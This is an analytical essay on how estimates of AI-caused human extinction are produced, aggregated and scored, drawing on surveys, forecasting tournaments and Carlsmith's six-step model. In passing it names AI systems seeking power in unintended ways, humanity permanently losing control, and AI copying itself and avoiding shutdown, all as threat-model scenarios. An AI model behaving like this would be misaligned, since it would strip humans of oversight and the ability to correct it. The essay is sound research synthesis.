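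The other major objection was that each person's answers aren't independent. Suppose one person gives all six steps 10% and another gives them all 99%. Their overall probabilities are one in a million and about 94%, with an average of 47%. If you mix their answers step by step, the average falls to 2.6%, because most of the mixtures combine low answers from one person with high answers from the other, which matches neither person's view. Bates called this the essay's biggest limitation, and checked its effect by keeping each respondent's six answers together.

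| Treatment of the 42 respondents | Geometric mean of odds | Arithmetic mean |
|---|---|---|
| Answers mixed between respondents | 1.6% | 9.7% |
| Each respondent's answers kept together | 2.3% | 17.3% |

The figures range from 1.6% to 17.3%, although they all come from the same respondents' answers. Removing the highest and lowest tenth of the answers to each question before mixing the rest raised the geometric mean of odds from 1.6% to about 7%. Other readers questioned the six-step model itself, because a model that requires every step to happen tends to give lower figures than one with several separate routes to disaster.

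Bates's argument that the spread matters for planning is stronger. In a reply to a commenter, Bates compared the situation to buying a house with a 10% yearly risk of fire. A builder then mentions that houses wired by an electrician called Smith have a 50% risk, and all others have a 1% risk. The overall risk may still be 10%, but it now makes sense to find out who wired the house, which the 10% figure alone gave you no reason to do. If it was Smith, it would make sense to rewire or sell it, and if it wasn't, you can largely stop worrying.

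For this to work with AI, the spread has to describe different ways the world might be, and a survey that collects one probability from each person doesn't show whether it does. One commenter imagined a respondent who thinks survival depends on something like a coin toss in 2040, and another who thinks controlling AI is either very easy or nearly impossible, with even odds. Both would answer 50%, so the survey would record them identically, but research could resolve only the second respondent's uncertainty. The simulation treated the spread of opinion among 42 people as second-order uncertainty about one world.

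## Calibration, and why a small extinction probability cannot be checked

When forecasters disagree as widely as the people in Bates's survey did, the usual remedy is to check their earlier forecasts on similar questions with known answers and trust whoever did best. Nobody can build such a record for extinction, partly because even a century without extinction would be only weak evidence for a forecast of 0.1% over one of 10%.

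### How calibration works

A forecaster is *calibrated* if events they give a 10% chance happen 10% of the time, events they give a 60% chance happen 60% of the time, and so on. *Refinement revisited with connections to Bayes error, conditional entropy and calibrated classifiers* uses the standard example of a weather forecaster who announces a chance of rain every day. Suppose she said 10% on 200 days and it rained on 24 of them (12%), and she said 70% on 100 days and it rained on 60 of them (60%). Her low forecasts were slightly too low and her high forecasts were too high.

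Statisticians summarise these gaps as (1/N) Σ nₖ(fₖ − oₖ)². Here fₖ is a stated probability, nₖ is the number of times she used it, oₖ is the fraction of those times that rain followed, and N is the total number of forecasts. Her score is (200 × 0.02² + 100 × 0.1²) / 300, or 0.0036, where zero would mean perfect calibration.

*Probability aggregation in time-series* (2014) points out that calibration alone doesn't make a forecast useful. A good forecaster also gives higher chances of rain on wet days than on dry ones. It rained on 28% of those 300 days, so someone who forecast a 28% chance every morning would have been perfectly calibrated but no help in deciding when to take an umbrella.

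Calibration can be checked using forecasts of different kinds of events. A person's 1% forecasts might concern a coup, a bank failure and a record flood, and someone can still count how many of those events happened. So a person who estimates the risk of extinction could have a track record with small probabilities in general, though that record might not be evidence of how accurate their extinction estimate is.

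### Scoring a single forecast

A *scoring rule* grades a forecast once the outcome is known. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) used the two most common ones. The *Brier score* is (f − x)², where f is the stated probability and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The *logarithmic score* is −ln(f) if the event happens and −ln(1 − f) if it doesn't. A lower score is better under both rules.

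Under both rules, forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability they believe. If a forecaster believes the probability is q but states f, their expected Brier score is q(1 − f)² + (1 − q)f², which simplifies to (f − q)² + q(1 − q). This is lowest when f equals q.

| Forecast | Brier, no event | Log, no event | Brier, event | Log, event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | infinite |
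| 0.1% | 0.000001 | 0.001 | 0.998 | 6.91 |
| 1% | 0.0001 | 0.010 | 0.980 | 4.61 |
| 10% | 0.01 | 0.105 | 0.810 | 2.30 |

If the event is extinction, only the two "no event" columns can ever be used, because nobody would be alive to use the others. A forecaster who is scored only if humanity survives receives a Brier penalty of f², where f is the stated probability of extinction. They get the best score by stating zero, whatever they believe.

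The Brier score is also insensitive to errors among small probabilities. If the true risk is 1%, a forecaster who says 0.1% is wrong by a factor of ten, but the mistake adds only 0.000081 to their expected score, compared with 0.014 under the logarithmic rule. For this reason, Tetlock and colleagues recommend the logarithmic rule for cataclysms, but its heavy penalty applies only when the cataclysm happens.

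Survival is weak evidence under any scoring rule. A forecaster who put extinction this century at 0.1% gave survival a probability of 99.9%, and one who put it at 10% gave survival 90%. Surviving the century would therefore favour the 0.1% forecaster by a factor of only 0.999 / 0.9, or 1.11. Someone who began with equal confidence in the two would end with 52.6% on the 0.1% forecaster and 47.4% on the 10% forecaster. Between forecasters at 0.1% and 1%, the factor is only 1.009. Extinction would favour the 10% forecaster over the 0.1% forecaster by a factor of 100, but nobody would be alive to use that evidence.

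### How many safe trials it would take

Weak evidence adds up over enough repetitions. By the same reasoning as in the confidence-interval example, a statistician rejects a stated risk p at the 95% level once the chance of n safe trials in a row, (1 − p)ⁿ, falls to 5% or less. This takes n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) trials, or roughly 3/p.

| Stated risk per century | Safe trials needed | Time needed |
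|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 2,900 years |
| 1% | 299 | 29,900 years |
| 0.1% | about 3,000 | about 300,000 years |
| 0.0001% (pandemics in the 2015 report) | about 3 million | about 300 million years |

The calculation assumes that the trials are independent and equally risky, and neither assumption is plausible for AI. There is only one Earth, and what people learn in one century affects the next. Humanity's long survival is evidence about natural hazards, but advanced AI did not exist in those earlier centuries.

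A safe record can rule out only high probabilities. Twenty-nine safe trials would reject a 10% risk per trial, but 5% and 0.0001% would both remain possible.

*False Dichotomy Alert* (Tetlock, Lu and Mellers, 2022) describes sceptics' view that it may take centuries to discover who is well calibrated about extreme events, and that even then the answer will come from a single run of history. On this view, nobody can say how lucky the world has been to avoid a third world war.

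### Near-term questions

One substitute is to score forecasters on questions that resolve early and trust the most accurate ones on distant questions. The organisers of XPT, a 2022 tournament on threats to humanity, asked 172 questions with a wide range of dates. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers the 38 that had resolved by mid-2025.

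Both groups of participants underestimated AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities participants had assigned to the results that AI systems later achieved.

| Result | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
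| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Each result favours the experts by a factor of 2.2 to 3.7, far more than the 1.11 from a century of survival. Together, the four results would favour the experts by about 65 to 1 if they were independent. They aren't, because language models improved at many things at once, so anyone who missed the general trend was likely to miss all four.

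The experts were less accurate than the superforecasters on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median forecasts were $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. Specialists may tend to expect rapid change in their own field, which would have made their forecasts more accurate in AI but less accurate in climate technology. If so, this tendency could partly explain the experts' higher estimates of AI risk, and the AI results alone don't show that those estimates are right.

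The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Both experts and superforecasters did much better than educated members of the public, but individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other that current trends would continue. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation but still did not beat the trend rule. The institute attributes the simple rules' success partly to the many questions about unlikely events that didn't happen, on which a forecast of zero gets a perfect score.

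The institute then compared each participant's short-term accuracy with their estimates of long-term risks. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. Accuracy on these questions may be unrelated to judgement about extinction, or 38 questions may be too few to measure accuracy well, and noisy scores would also push the correlations towards zero. Either way, nobody can yet use the scores to choose between a high estimate and a low one. Even a clear correlation would show only what the better short-term forecasters believe about extinction.

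Forecasters have made the same kind of error about AI elsewhere. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes an experiment that Jacob Steinhardt ran from 2021 to 2023, in which AI experts and superforecasters systematically underestimated progress on benchmarks such as MATH. Forecasters could reasonably correct for this when predicting the next benchmark, but it is less clear how they should correct an extinction estimate. Faster progress brings any danger closer and leaves less time to prepare, but someone who misjudges when capable AI will arrive can still be right about whether it will be dangerous.

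### Rare events and distant dates

Much of the evidence that some people are reliably good at forecasting comes from tournaments that the research arm of the US intelligence services sponsored between 2011 and 2015. The organisers chose events that looked between 10% and 90% likely, because questions with obvious answers don't separate good forecasters from bad ones. One such question, given as an example by Tetlock and colleagues, is whether more than 100 million people will die in a nuclear war tomorrow.

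Tetlock, Lu and Mellers were replying to the risk writer Nassim Taleb and his co-authors, who had argued that success in such tournaments isn't evidence of skill at forecasting extreme events. They agreed that there are sound statistical reasons to expect the benefit of superforecasting methods to fall towards zero as events become rarer, and said that nobody had tested how rare events must be before the benefit disappears. But they argued that people who want to prepare for disasters still have to decide which ones are worth preparing for, and so make probability judgements whether or not they write them down. This is a good reason to try to improve estimates of small probabilities, but it isn't evidence that anyone's estimates are accurate.

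Some evidence suggests that people estimate small probabilities badly. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) cites a study in which college graduates estimated existential risks from AI. Their answers differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how the researchers asked, so at least one set of answers must be badly wrong. The estimates were much lower when the question included examples of the odds of rare events.

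Calculating the risk doesn't automatically solve the problem. In *Probing the Improbable*, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) point out that a calculated risk holds only if the argument behind it is sound. Suppose a model puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion, but there is a one in a thousand chance that the model is seriously flawed, and if it is, the risk is one in a thousand. The overall risk is then about one in a million, a thousand times the calculated figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the model is flawed.

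The limited evidence on long-range forecasts is more encouraging. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, found that old forecasts are hard to assess because many were vague, and that the data needed to check even the precise ones may be missing. In the long-range study, Tetlock and colleagues avoided some of these problems by using forecasts that Philip Tetlock had collected in 1988 and 1997. Specialists and other well-informed people had estimated the chances that particular countries would openly acquire nuclear weapons, or have their borders change, within 5, 10 and 25 years.

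Experts on nuclear proliferation forecast more accurately than non-experts, with an average Brier score of 0.034 against 0.057 (lower is better). They also beat a rule that used the true frequency of change, which nobody could have known in advance. Experts on borders did no better than non-experts (0.097 against 0.092), and errors grew about 2.5 times faster for borders than for nuclear weapons as forecasts looked further ahead. So forecasting skill can last for 25 years in some subjects, but expertise doesn't guarantee it.

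These events weren't rare, however. Over 25 years, 12% of the nuclear questions and 23% of the border questions ended in change, and the researchers excluded types of event with a frequency below 5%. Participants could answer only in multiples of 10% and had to round anything below 5% down to zero. As a result, 65% of answers were zero, so the study can't show whether anyone could tell 1% from 0.1%. The samples were also small, with 13 forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997, and the researchers acknowledge that they asked easy questions in a calm period.

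The 1997 group also estimated the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat. That is about as close as this kind of research comes to a catastrophe forecast whose outcome is partly known.

| Period starting in 1997 | Proliferation experts | Others |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 5% | 13% |
| 25 years | 11% | 18% |
| 50 years | 29% | 30% |
| 100 years | 40% | 42% |

No nuclear war broke out in the first 25 years, so the experts have the better Brier score so far, 0.01 against 0.06. If one had broken out before 2007, they would have had the worse score, 0.85 against 0.73. Because the ranking depends on a single outcome, it is weak evidence that the experts judged the danger better.

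The experts' advantage doesn't help with longer periods, because the two groups gave nearly the same answers for those. On average, the experts put the risk at 5% over a decade and 40% over a century, which is what a steady risk would give. The others said 13% over a decade and 42% over a century, but a steady risk of 13% a decade would compound to 75%. They may have expected the world to become safer, or they may have raised their estimates too little for the longer period, as the researchers found people who started at 10% or more tended to do. Anyone asked about the risk "by 2100" could make the same mistake.

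### Forecasting other forecasters

Another approach, *reciprocal scoring*, judges forecasts against other people's forecasts, in place of the missing outcome. The organisers divide forecasters with good track records into separate groups, and pay each person according to how close their forecast is to another group's median. If everyone expects the others to research the question and answer honestly, the best strategy is to do the same.

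*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) tested this with ten questions on topics such as the weather, share prices and COVID-19 cases, whose answers would all be known in less than four weeks. It randomly assigned 1,284 people to three groups. One group could win $100 for accuracy under the Brier rule, another could win it for matching a panel of superforecasters (reciprocal scoring), and the third had a prize awarded by lottery. On the main measure, reciprocal scoring did as well as Brier scoring (median error scores of −0.52 and −0.53, where lower is better), and both beat the lottery group's −0.34. On a second measure, which accounted for people's full range of uncertainty, reciprocal scoring did slightly but significantly worse than Brier scoring.

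This test does not include the main difficulty with extinction, which is that forecasts can't be scored against the outcome. The superforecasters in the experiment were competing for a prize based on real outcomes, so people who tried to match them were trying to match forecasts that were tied to reality. In a tournament about extinction, every group would be trying to match another group's guess.

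Karger and colleagues illustrate the danger of rewarding agreement with three people who must forecast deaths from pandemics over the next century and win a prize only if they agree. They could all say zero without doing any work, all say 100 million after a quick search, or all say 500 million after serious modelling. Once everyone has settled on one of these answers, nobody gains by changing theirs. Karger and colleagues show that if one participant is known to work hard regardless, and everyone expects hard work to lead to the same answer, only the 500 million answer remains stable. The second assumption is hard to accept for AI, because well-informed people who have studied the subject at length still disagree.

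Forecasters might also report what they expect a biased group to say, ignore private information that the others lack, or collude with a friend on another team. The paper suggests using large teams, anonymity and forecasters with proven records. These remedies seem adequate against laziness and cheating but do little about a mistake that everyone shares. If a field has converged on 5%, a forecaster with good reasons to believe 0.1% or 30% earns the most by saying 5%.

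Such questions are also easy to misread. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute began the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a repeated survey of AI experts, superforecasters and the public. An early question described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress, and asked what percentage of the panel would choose each as the best match for the world at the end of 2030. The experts' average answer for rapid progress was 23%, and the institute first reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress. Readers pointed out that a predicted share of votes isn't a probability, and the institute corrected its report.

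The share of the panel that a panelist expects to choose rapid progress can differ a lot from the probability he gives it. Suppose a panelist gives rapid progress a 10% chance, and expects 85% of the panel to choose it if it happens and 15% to choose it if it doesn't. The expected share is 0.1 × 85% + 0.9 × 15%, or 22%. Another panelist who gives rapid progress a 22% chance and expects the whole panel to choose correctly would also answer 22%. Nobody can recover their beliefs from their answers. At least one respondent also said he had misread the question.

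The institute's wording was sensible because people may still disagree in 2030 about how fast progress has been, but they can count votes. It has since used a vote to settle a question about AGI, too. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert gives an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. A vote can settle a dispute about a definition, but it can't settle a question about extinction because the panel would have to survive to vote.

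### Early indicators

Forecasters can also look for events in the next few years that should change the long-term estimate. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%. The two groups worked together to find questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates most.

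Probability theory limits how far an indicator can raise someone's estimate of a catastrophe. If E is the catastrophe and I is the indicator, P(E given I) can't exceed P(E) / P(I). A sceptic who gives the catastrophe a 0.12% chance and the indicator a 10% chance can therefore rise to 1.2% at most. To reach 20%, they would have to see an indicator they had given no more than a 0.6% chance. Questions that could close the gap are hard to find because they need a possible answer that sceptics consider very unlikely.

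People who agree about what an indicator means may still disagree about the risk, and evidence they all interpret the same way can widen the gap between their estimates. For example, a discovery ten times more likely if catastrophe is coming than if it isn't would move the sceptics from 0.12% to about 1.2% and the concerned group from 20% to 71%.

A forecast about an indicator also covers both whether the indicator will appear and how much danger it implies. In 2030, people will be able to score only the first part. For extinction, the concerned and the sceptical disagree most sharply about the second.

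One XPT question of this sort, due in 2030, is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Experts gave this 9% and superforecasters 1%. If he does, the result will favour the experts by a factor of nine, and if he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters by a factor of only 1.09. A "yes" would be strong evidence about who understood AI progress, but it wouldn't settle whether AGI is likely to kill everyone.

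Indicators can also become outdated quickly. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures a model's *time horizon*, which is the length of software task, in hours of a human expert's work, that the model completes with a given success rate. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked LEAP's members to forecast the longest horizon at 80% success by the end of the year. The experts' median was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR reported a model with a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. A METR researcher wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that forecasts made about a month earlier, early that year, "already feel much too conservative".

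METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its existing tasks. If a forecaster tied a risk estimate to a horizon of, say, 100 hours, no one could tell whether AI had reached it until someone built harder tasks.

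## How AI extinction estimates are produced and why they spread so widely

Every published probability of AI ending humanity rests on someone's judgement, because there are no past cases to count. Researchers have collected these judgements through mass surveys, a tournament, a standing panel and long debates between small groups, and a few people have calculated their own figure from several component estimates. The results range from practically zero to near certainty. Part of that spread is real disagreement about AI, but much of it arises because people have answered different questions.

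### Surveys of AI researchers

Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has led a series of surveys of AI researchers since 2016. In autumn 2023 her team wrote to about 20,000 people who had published in six leading AI conferences and journals, and 2,778 of them took part. According to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the team randomly gave each respondent one of three questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The questions differed in what would cause this.

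| Cause named in the question | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

A minority of very high answers pulls the means far above the medians. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that the middle 90% of answers to the first question ran from 0% to 70%. Depending on the question, 41% to 51% of researchers answered 10% or more, so 10%, the top of the 2015 range, is near the middle of these answers.

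Losing control of AI is one of the ways AI advances could cause the outcome, so it can't be more likely than all the ways together. Yet the researchers who were asked about loss of control gave higher answers. The first two means differ by about 2.7 standard errors, so chance is an unlikely explanation, and the 2022 survey shows the same pattern. Naming a particular danger probably made it easier to imagine. Adding a 100-year limit made hardly any difference. Respondents may expect nearly all the danger to come within a century, or they may have paid little attention to the limit.

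Grace (2025), in *FAQ*, responds to some readers who suspected that people already worried about AI were more likely to reply, and gives good reasons to think this didn't produce the 5% median. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, and 95% of the people who answered any question reached the end. Those who had given little or no thought to smarter-than-human machines had the same median as everyone else. Grace acknowledges that the questions don't separate extinction from disempowerment. Some respondents wrote comments about outcomes other than extinction, so quoting the 5% as the chance that everybody dies probably overstates what they meant.

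These figures are also getting old. AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2024, but in October 2025 Grace described the results as "coming soon", and in November 2026 Kauk was still using the 2023 answers for comparison. The 2023 respondents expected AI to take 22 years to prove theorems fit for the top mathematics journals. In October 2026 OpenAI released a collection of mathematical manuscripts, and *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) cites a *Le Monde* article in which a mathematician complains that the company has "annihilated" a field of research. Nobody knows how the same researchers would answer the extinction questions today.

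### The tournament

Participants in the XPT had months to think about their answers, while Grace's respondents had minutes. The 89 experts and 80 superforecasters first forecast individually, then compared forecasts in teams and tried to persuade one another. The organisers offered bonuses to people who both wrote persuasive arguments and did well under reciprocal scoring. These are the median estimates for AI by 2100.

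| Event | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years | 12% | 2.13% |
| AI causes human extinction | 3% | 0.38% |

The experts' median for extinction is about eight times the superforecasters', but individual answers varied far more. Excluding seven people who answered exactly zero, the middle 90% of answers ranged from about one in a million to 37%.

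The experts' knowledge and the superforecasters' skill were supposed to lead both groups to the same answers, but they didn't, as Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* recounts. *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants.

The choice of participants may explain part of the gap. About 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members consider AI a major danger, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Roughly half of the experts dropped out, against 19% of the superforecasters, so the experts who stayed may not be typical of their fields. Some participants also blamed the format. One doubted that anyone could settle such complex questions in comment threads, and another sometimes waited more than a week for a reply and had forgotten the argument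 by then.

People who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for nuclear weapons and biological threats, which knowledge of AI can't easily explain. Some forecasters seem to start with a general sense of how fragile the world is and apply it to each hazard.

### Slow and rapid progress

Forecasts of danger from AI depend on how capable the forecaster expects AI to become. When XPT's superforecasters assumed that AGI or something similarly transformative would exist by 2070, their median estimate of the probability of extinction by 2100 more than quadrupled.

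LEAP deals with this by asking for estimates under different rates of AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) describes the panel's ninth survey, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. Members estimated the chance that AI would directly cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid scenario, it can match or surpass the best people at mental and physical work. The table gives the experts' medians.

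| Catastrophe by | Slow AI progress | Rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

To get an overall estimate from this table, a person also needs to decide how likely each scenario is. If we leave out LEAP's moderate scenario for simplicity, someone who gives rapid progress a 10% chance arrives at 2.8% by 2100, and someone who gives it a 60% chance arrives at 6.8%. Two people could therefore agree on the risk in each scenario and still publish estimates that differ by more than a factor of two.

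In their written reasons, both optimists and pessimists said that faster progress would leave governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a catastrophe would grow large enough to kill a tenth of humanity, because some expected smaller disasters to prompt protective laws first. The median expert gave a 62% chance of a smaller disaster by 2050, defined as an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion in damage. The median superforecaster gave 70%.

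The panel also estimated the chance of an equally large catastrophe from any cause. Assuming rapid AI progress, the experts' median estimates by 2100 were 15% for all causes and 10% for AI. The Forecasting Research Institute calculated AI's share of the total risk for each respondent, and the median share was 67% with rapid progress and roughly 30% with slow progress. Respondents who gave AI a large share argued that it was becoming so involved in every other danger that a catastrophe without it was hard to imagine. The share therefore depends partly on how forecasters classify deaths. If a government uses AI to plan a nuclear strike, one forecaster may attribute the deaths to AI and another to nuclear war.

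The figures haven't simply risen with AI's abilities. In 2022, the experts in XPT gave a 12% chance of a catastrophe of this size, slightly more than LEAP's experts gave in 2026 even on the assumption of rapid progress. The two groups are made up of different people, though, and LEAP's members answer more quickly. They spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025).

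### Statements by individual researchers

The public is more likely to hear a single researcher's figure than a panel's median. On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned with a warning about superintelligent AI. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science work, supported him in a post on X, saying he saw a greater than 10% chance that AI "could kill all humans" within the next decade.

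This estimate changed as the press repeated it. Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'*, dropped the "more than", but told readers that Hubinger considered current risks low and was talking about a future without proper safeguards. McGreevy (2026), in *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'*, kept the "over", but the title in the page's code called him a "senior Anthropic official" who "admits" the risk, which suggests he had revealed a company secret. Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, described the researchers as acknowledging a "non-zero chance", a phrase that covers any probability above zero, even one in a billion.

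Hubinger also gives a range, 10% or more, which overlaps with the 2015 range only at 10%. The difference is larger than it looks because the two estimates cover different periods. A 10% chance over a century is about 1% per decade at a steady rate, so his minimum is around ten times the 2015 report's maximum per decade. The word "could" adds some ambiguity, since a 10% chance that AI becomes able to kill everyone is a weaker claim than a 10% chance that it does so.

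Other well-known estimates are just as hard to compare. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* lists Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, at about 50% with no stated time limit, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI at a reported 70% within three years without regulation or a coordinated slowdown. Scribner gives 99.99% for the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy and 10-25% for Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whose figure is for a "catastrophic outcome". The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, whose estimate is 10-20%, told CNN that anyone who estimates such probabilities "is really just making a wild guess". If he is right, his own range reflects his uncertainty more than it measures the risk.

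### One set of beliefs, many figures

The same person, with the same beliefs, can give very different numbers depending on the question. For example, someone might accept the LEAP experts' medians and think, in line with the XPT experts' medians, that a quarter of AI catastrophes would end in extinction.

| What the person estimates | Slow AI progress | Rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills more than 10% of humanity by 2100 | 2% | 10% |
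| AI causes extinction by 2100 | 0.5% | 2.5% |
| AI causes extinction by 2030 | 0.02% | 0.25% |

Using a quarter in every row is a simplification. The largest of the six figures is 500 times the smallest, and a journalist could call any of them "the risk from AI".

Estimates can also differ because studies define "catastrophe" differently. In late 2025, 272 experts in the study *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* gave 18 of 24 AI risks a more than 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years. LEAP's estimate was 1% by 2030 with rapid progress. Both could be right, because the study's examples of a catastrophic outcome were more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, while LEAP's threshold is over 800 million deaths.

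Estimates also depend on assumptions about safeguards. Williams's 70% applies only if nobody regulates or slows AI. Someone who agreed with that figure, but thought the risk would be 10% with such measures and gave the measures an even chance, would have an overall estimate of 40%. The wording of a survey question can also lead people to imagine a world without safeguards. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a poll of the audience at a Harvard event, which used the AI Impacts question but added a parenthesis containing the word "unimpeded". The mean answer was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% among the AI researchers. The added wording is one possible reason for the difference. Others are that the audience had chosen to attend an event about existential risk, that more than two years had passed since the earlier survey, and that people chose among bands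 such as 40-60% instead of writing down a number.

### What 22 forecasters disagreed about

Different definitions can't explain every gap between estimates. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* covers an eight-week project in April and May 2023, in which 11 people concerned about AI and 11 sceptics searched for early indicators. The two groups disagreed even though everyone used the same definition and deadline. The concerned group were experts suggested by the project's funder and members of the effective altruism community. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts.

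They estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant either extinction or a collapse that kept the population below one million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. A future in which billions of people live comfortably under the control of machines wouldn't count, although AI Impacts' respondents might well have called it disempowerment.

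The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20% during the project and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, which still left the concerned group's median nearly 170 times as high. Many participants attributed these small changes to something other than the discussion. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said that politicians and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously after OpenAI released GPT-4.

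The organisers found moderate evidence that the disagreement didn't come from participants failing to listen to one another. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31 hours, and each group could summarise the other's arguments well. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey, found that many AI experts had limited exposure to the central ideas of AI safety. Such unfamiliarity may explain some of the spread in large surveys, but it doesn't explain the gap between these two groups.

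Expectations about the next few years didn't explain much of the disagreement either. One of the best questions the participants found was whether a testing organisation would discover, before 2030, that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The organisers calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow a 22.7-point gap by 1.2 points.

The groups differed more about the longer term. The concerned group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the sceptics by 2450. They also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. Both groups were nevertheless confident that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 (the median probabilities were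 88% for the concerned group and 90% for the sceptics).

The two groups had been chosen because they disagreed, but their estimates for the next thousand years were similar. The concerned participants gave a 40% chance, and the sceptics 30%, to a wider set of bad outcomes that included the loss of half the population and very low human well-being. Part of the agreement comes from the longer period and part from the broader list of outcomes.

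These differences reflected two general outlooks. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. They distrusted arguments with many theoretical steps and said that demonstrations of dangerous behaviour would move them more. The concerned group started from the extinction of large mammals after humans arrived on most continents, which is similar to the reference class that Freitas Groff used. Neither starting point is unreasonable, and neither group could find a fact that persuaded the other to abandon its own. The groups were closer on what to do about AI than on the probabilities, and one sceptic wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk."

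### Multiplying a chain of steps

Some researchers try to improve on gut feeling by breaking the path to disaster into steps. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith did this in 2021 in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, which supplied the model for Bates's survey. He considered AI that can plan, understand its situation and outperform people at important tasks. He gave each step a probability, assuming the earlier ones had happened.

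| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| Building such AI becomes possible and affordable by 2070 | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build it | 80% |
| Safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some systems in use seek power in unintended ways and do great damage | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
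| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying Carlsmith's probabilities for each step gives about 5.1%. In 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. Reviewers of his report gave estimates ranging from 0.00002% to more than 77%, a nearly four-million-fold difference. Breaking the question into steps at least let readers see where they disagreed with him, which a single figure of 5% would not have done.

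Small disagreements about the steps can make a large difference to the final estimate. Raising each of Carlsmith's probabilities by ten percentage points (capped at 100%) gives a product of 12.7%, while lowering each by ten points gives 1.6%.

Multiplying the probabilities of a chain of steps can also bias the result downwards. People rarely give any step 100%, so each additional step tends to lower the product. Someone who gives each of six steps towards disaster 80% arrives at 26%. If they instead divided survival into six steps, such as governments acting in time and safety research succeeding, and gave each of those 80%, survival would have a 26% chance and disaster 74%. People may also forget to assume that the earlier steps have happened when they estimate a later one. For example, if safe AI turns out to be much harder to build, the later failures become more likely, and a person who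 ignores this will underestimate their probability.

Multiplying steps can also make an estimate too high. If one step has a true chance of one in ten thousand, a respondent who finds such numbers unnatural may write 5%, which makes the product 500 times too high. People who know very little about a step also often choose a number near even odds. Six steps at 60% each give 4.7%, which is close to Carlsmith's original answer and to the most common figure in XPT's briefing material. Three steps at 60% would give 22%, and ten would give 0.6%. I don't think Carlsmith chose his numbers this way, since he argued for them at length, but a respondent who filled in the form without much thought would also end up near 5%.

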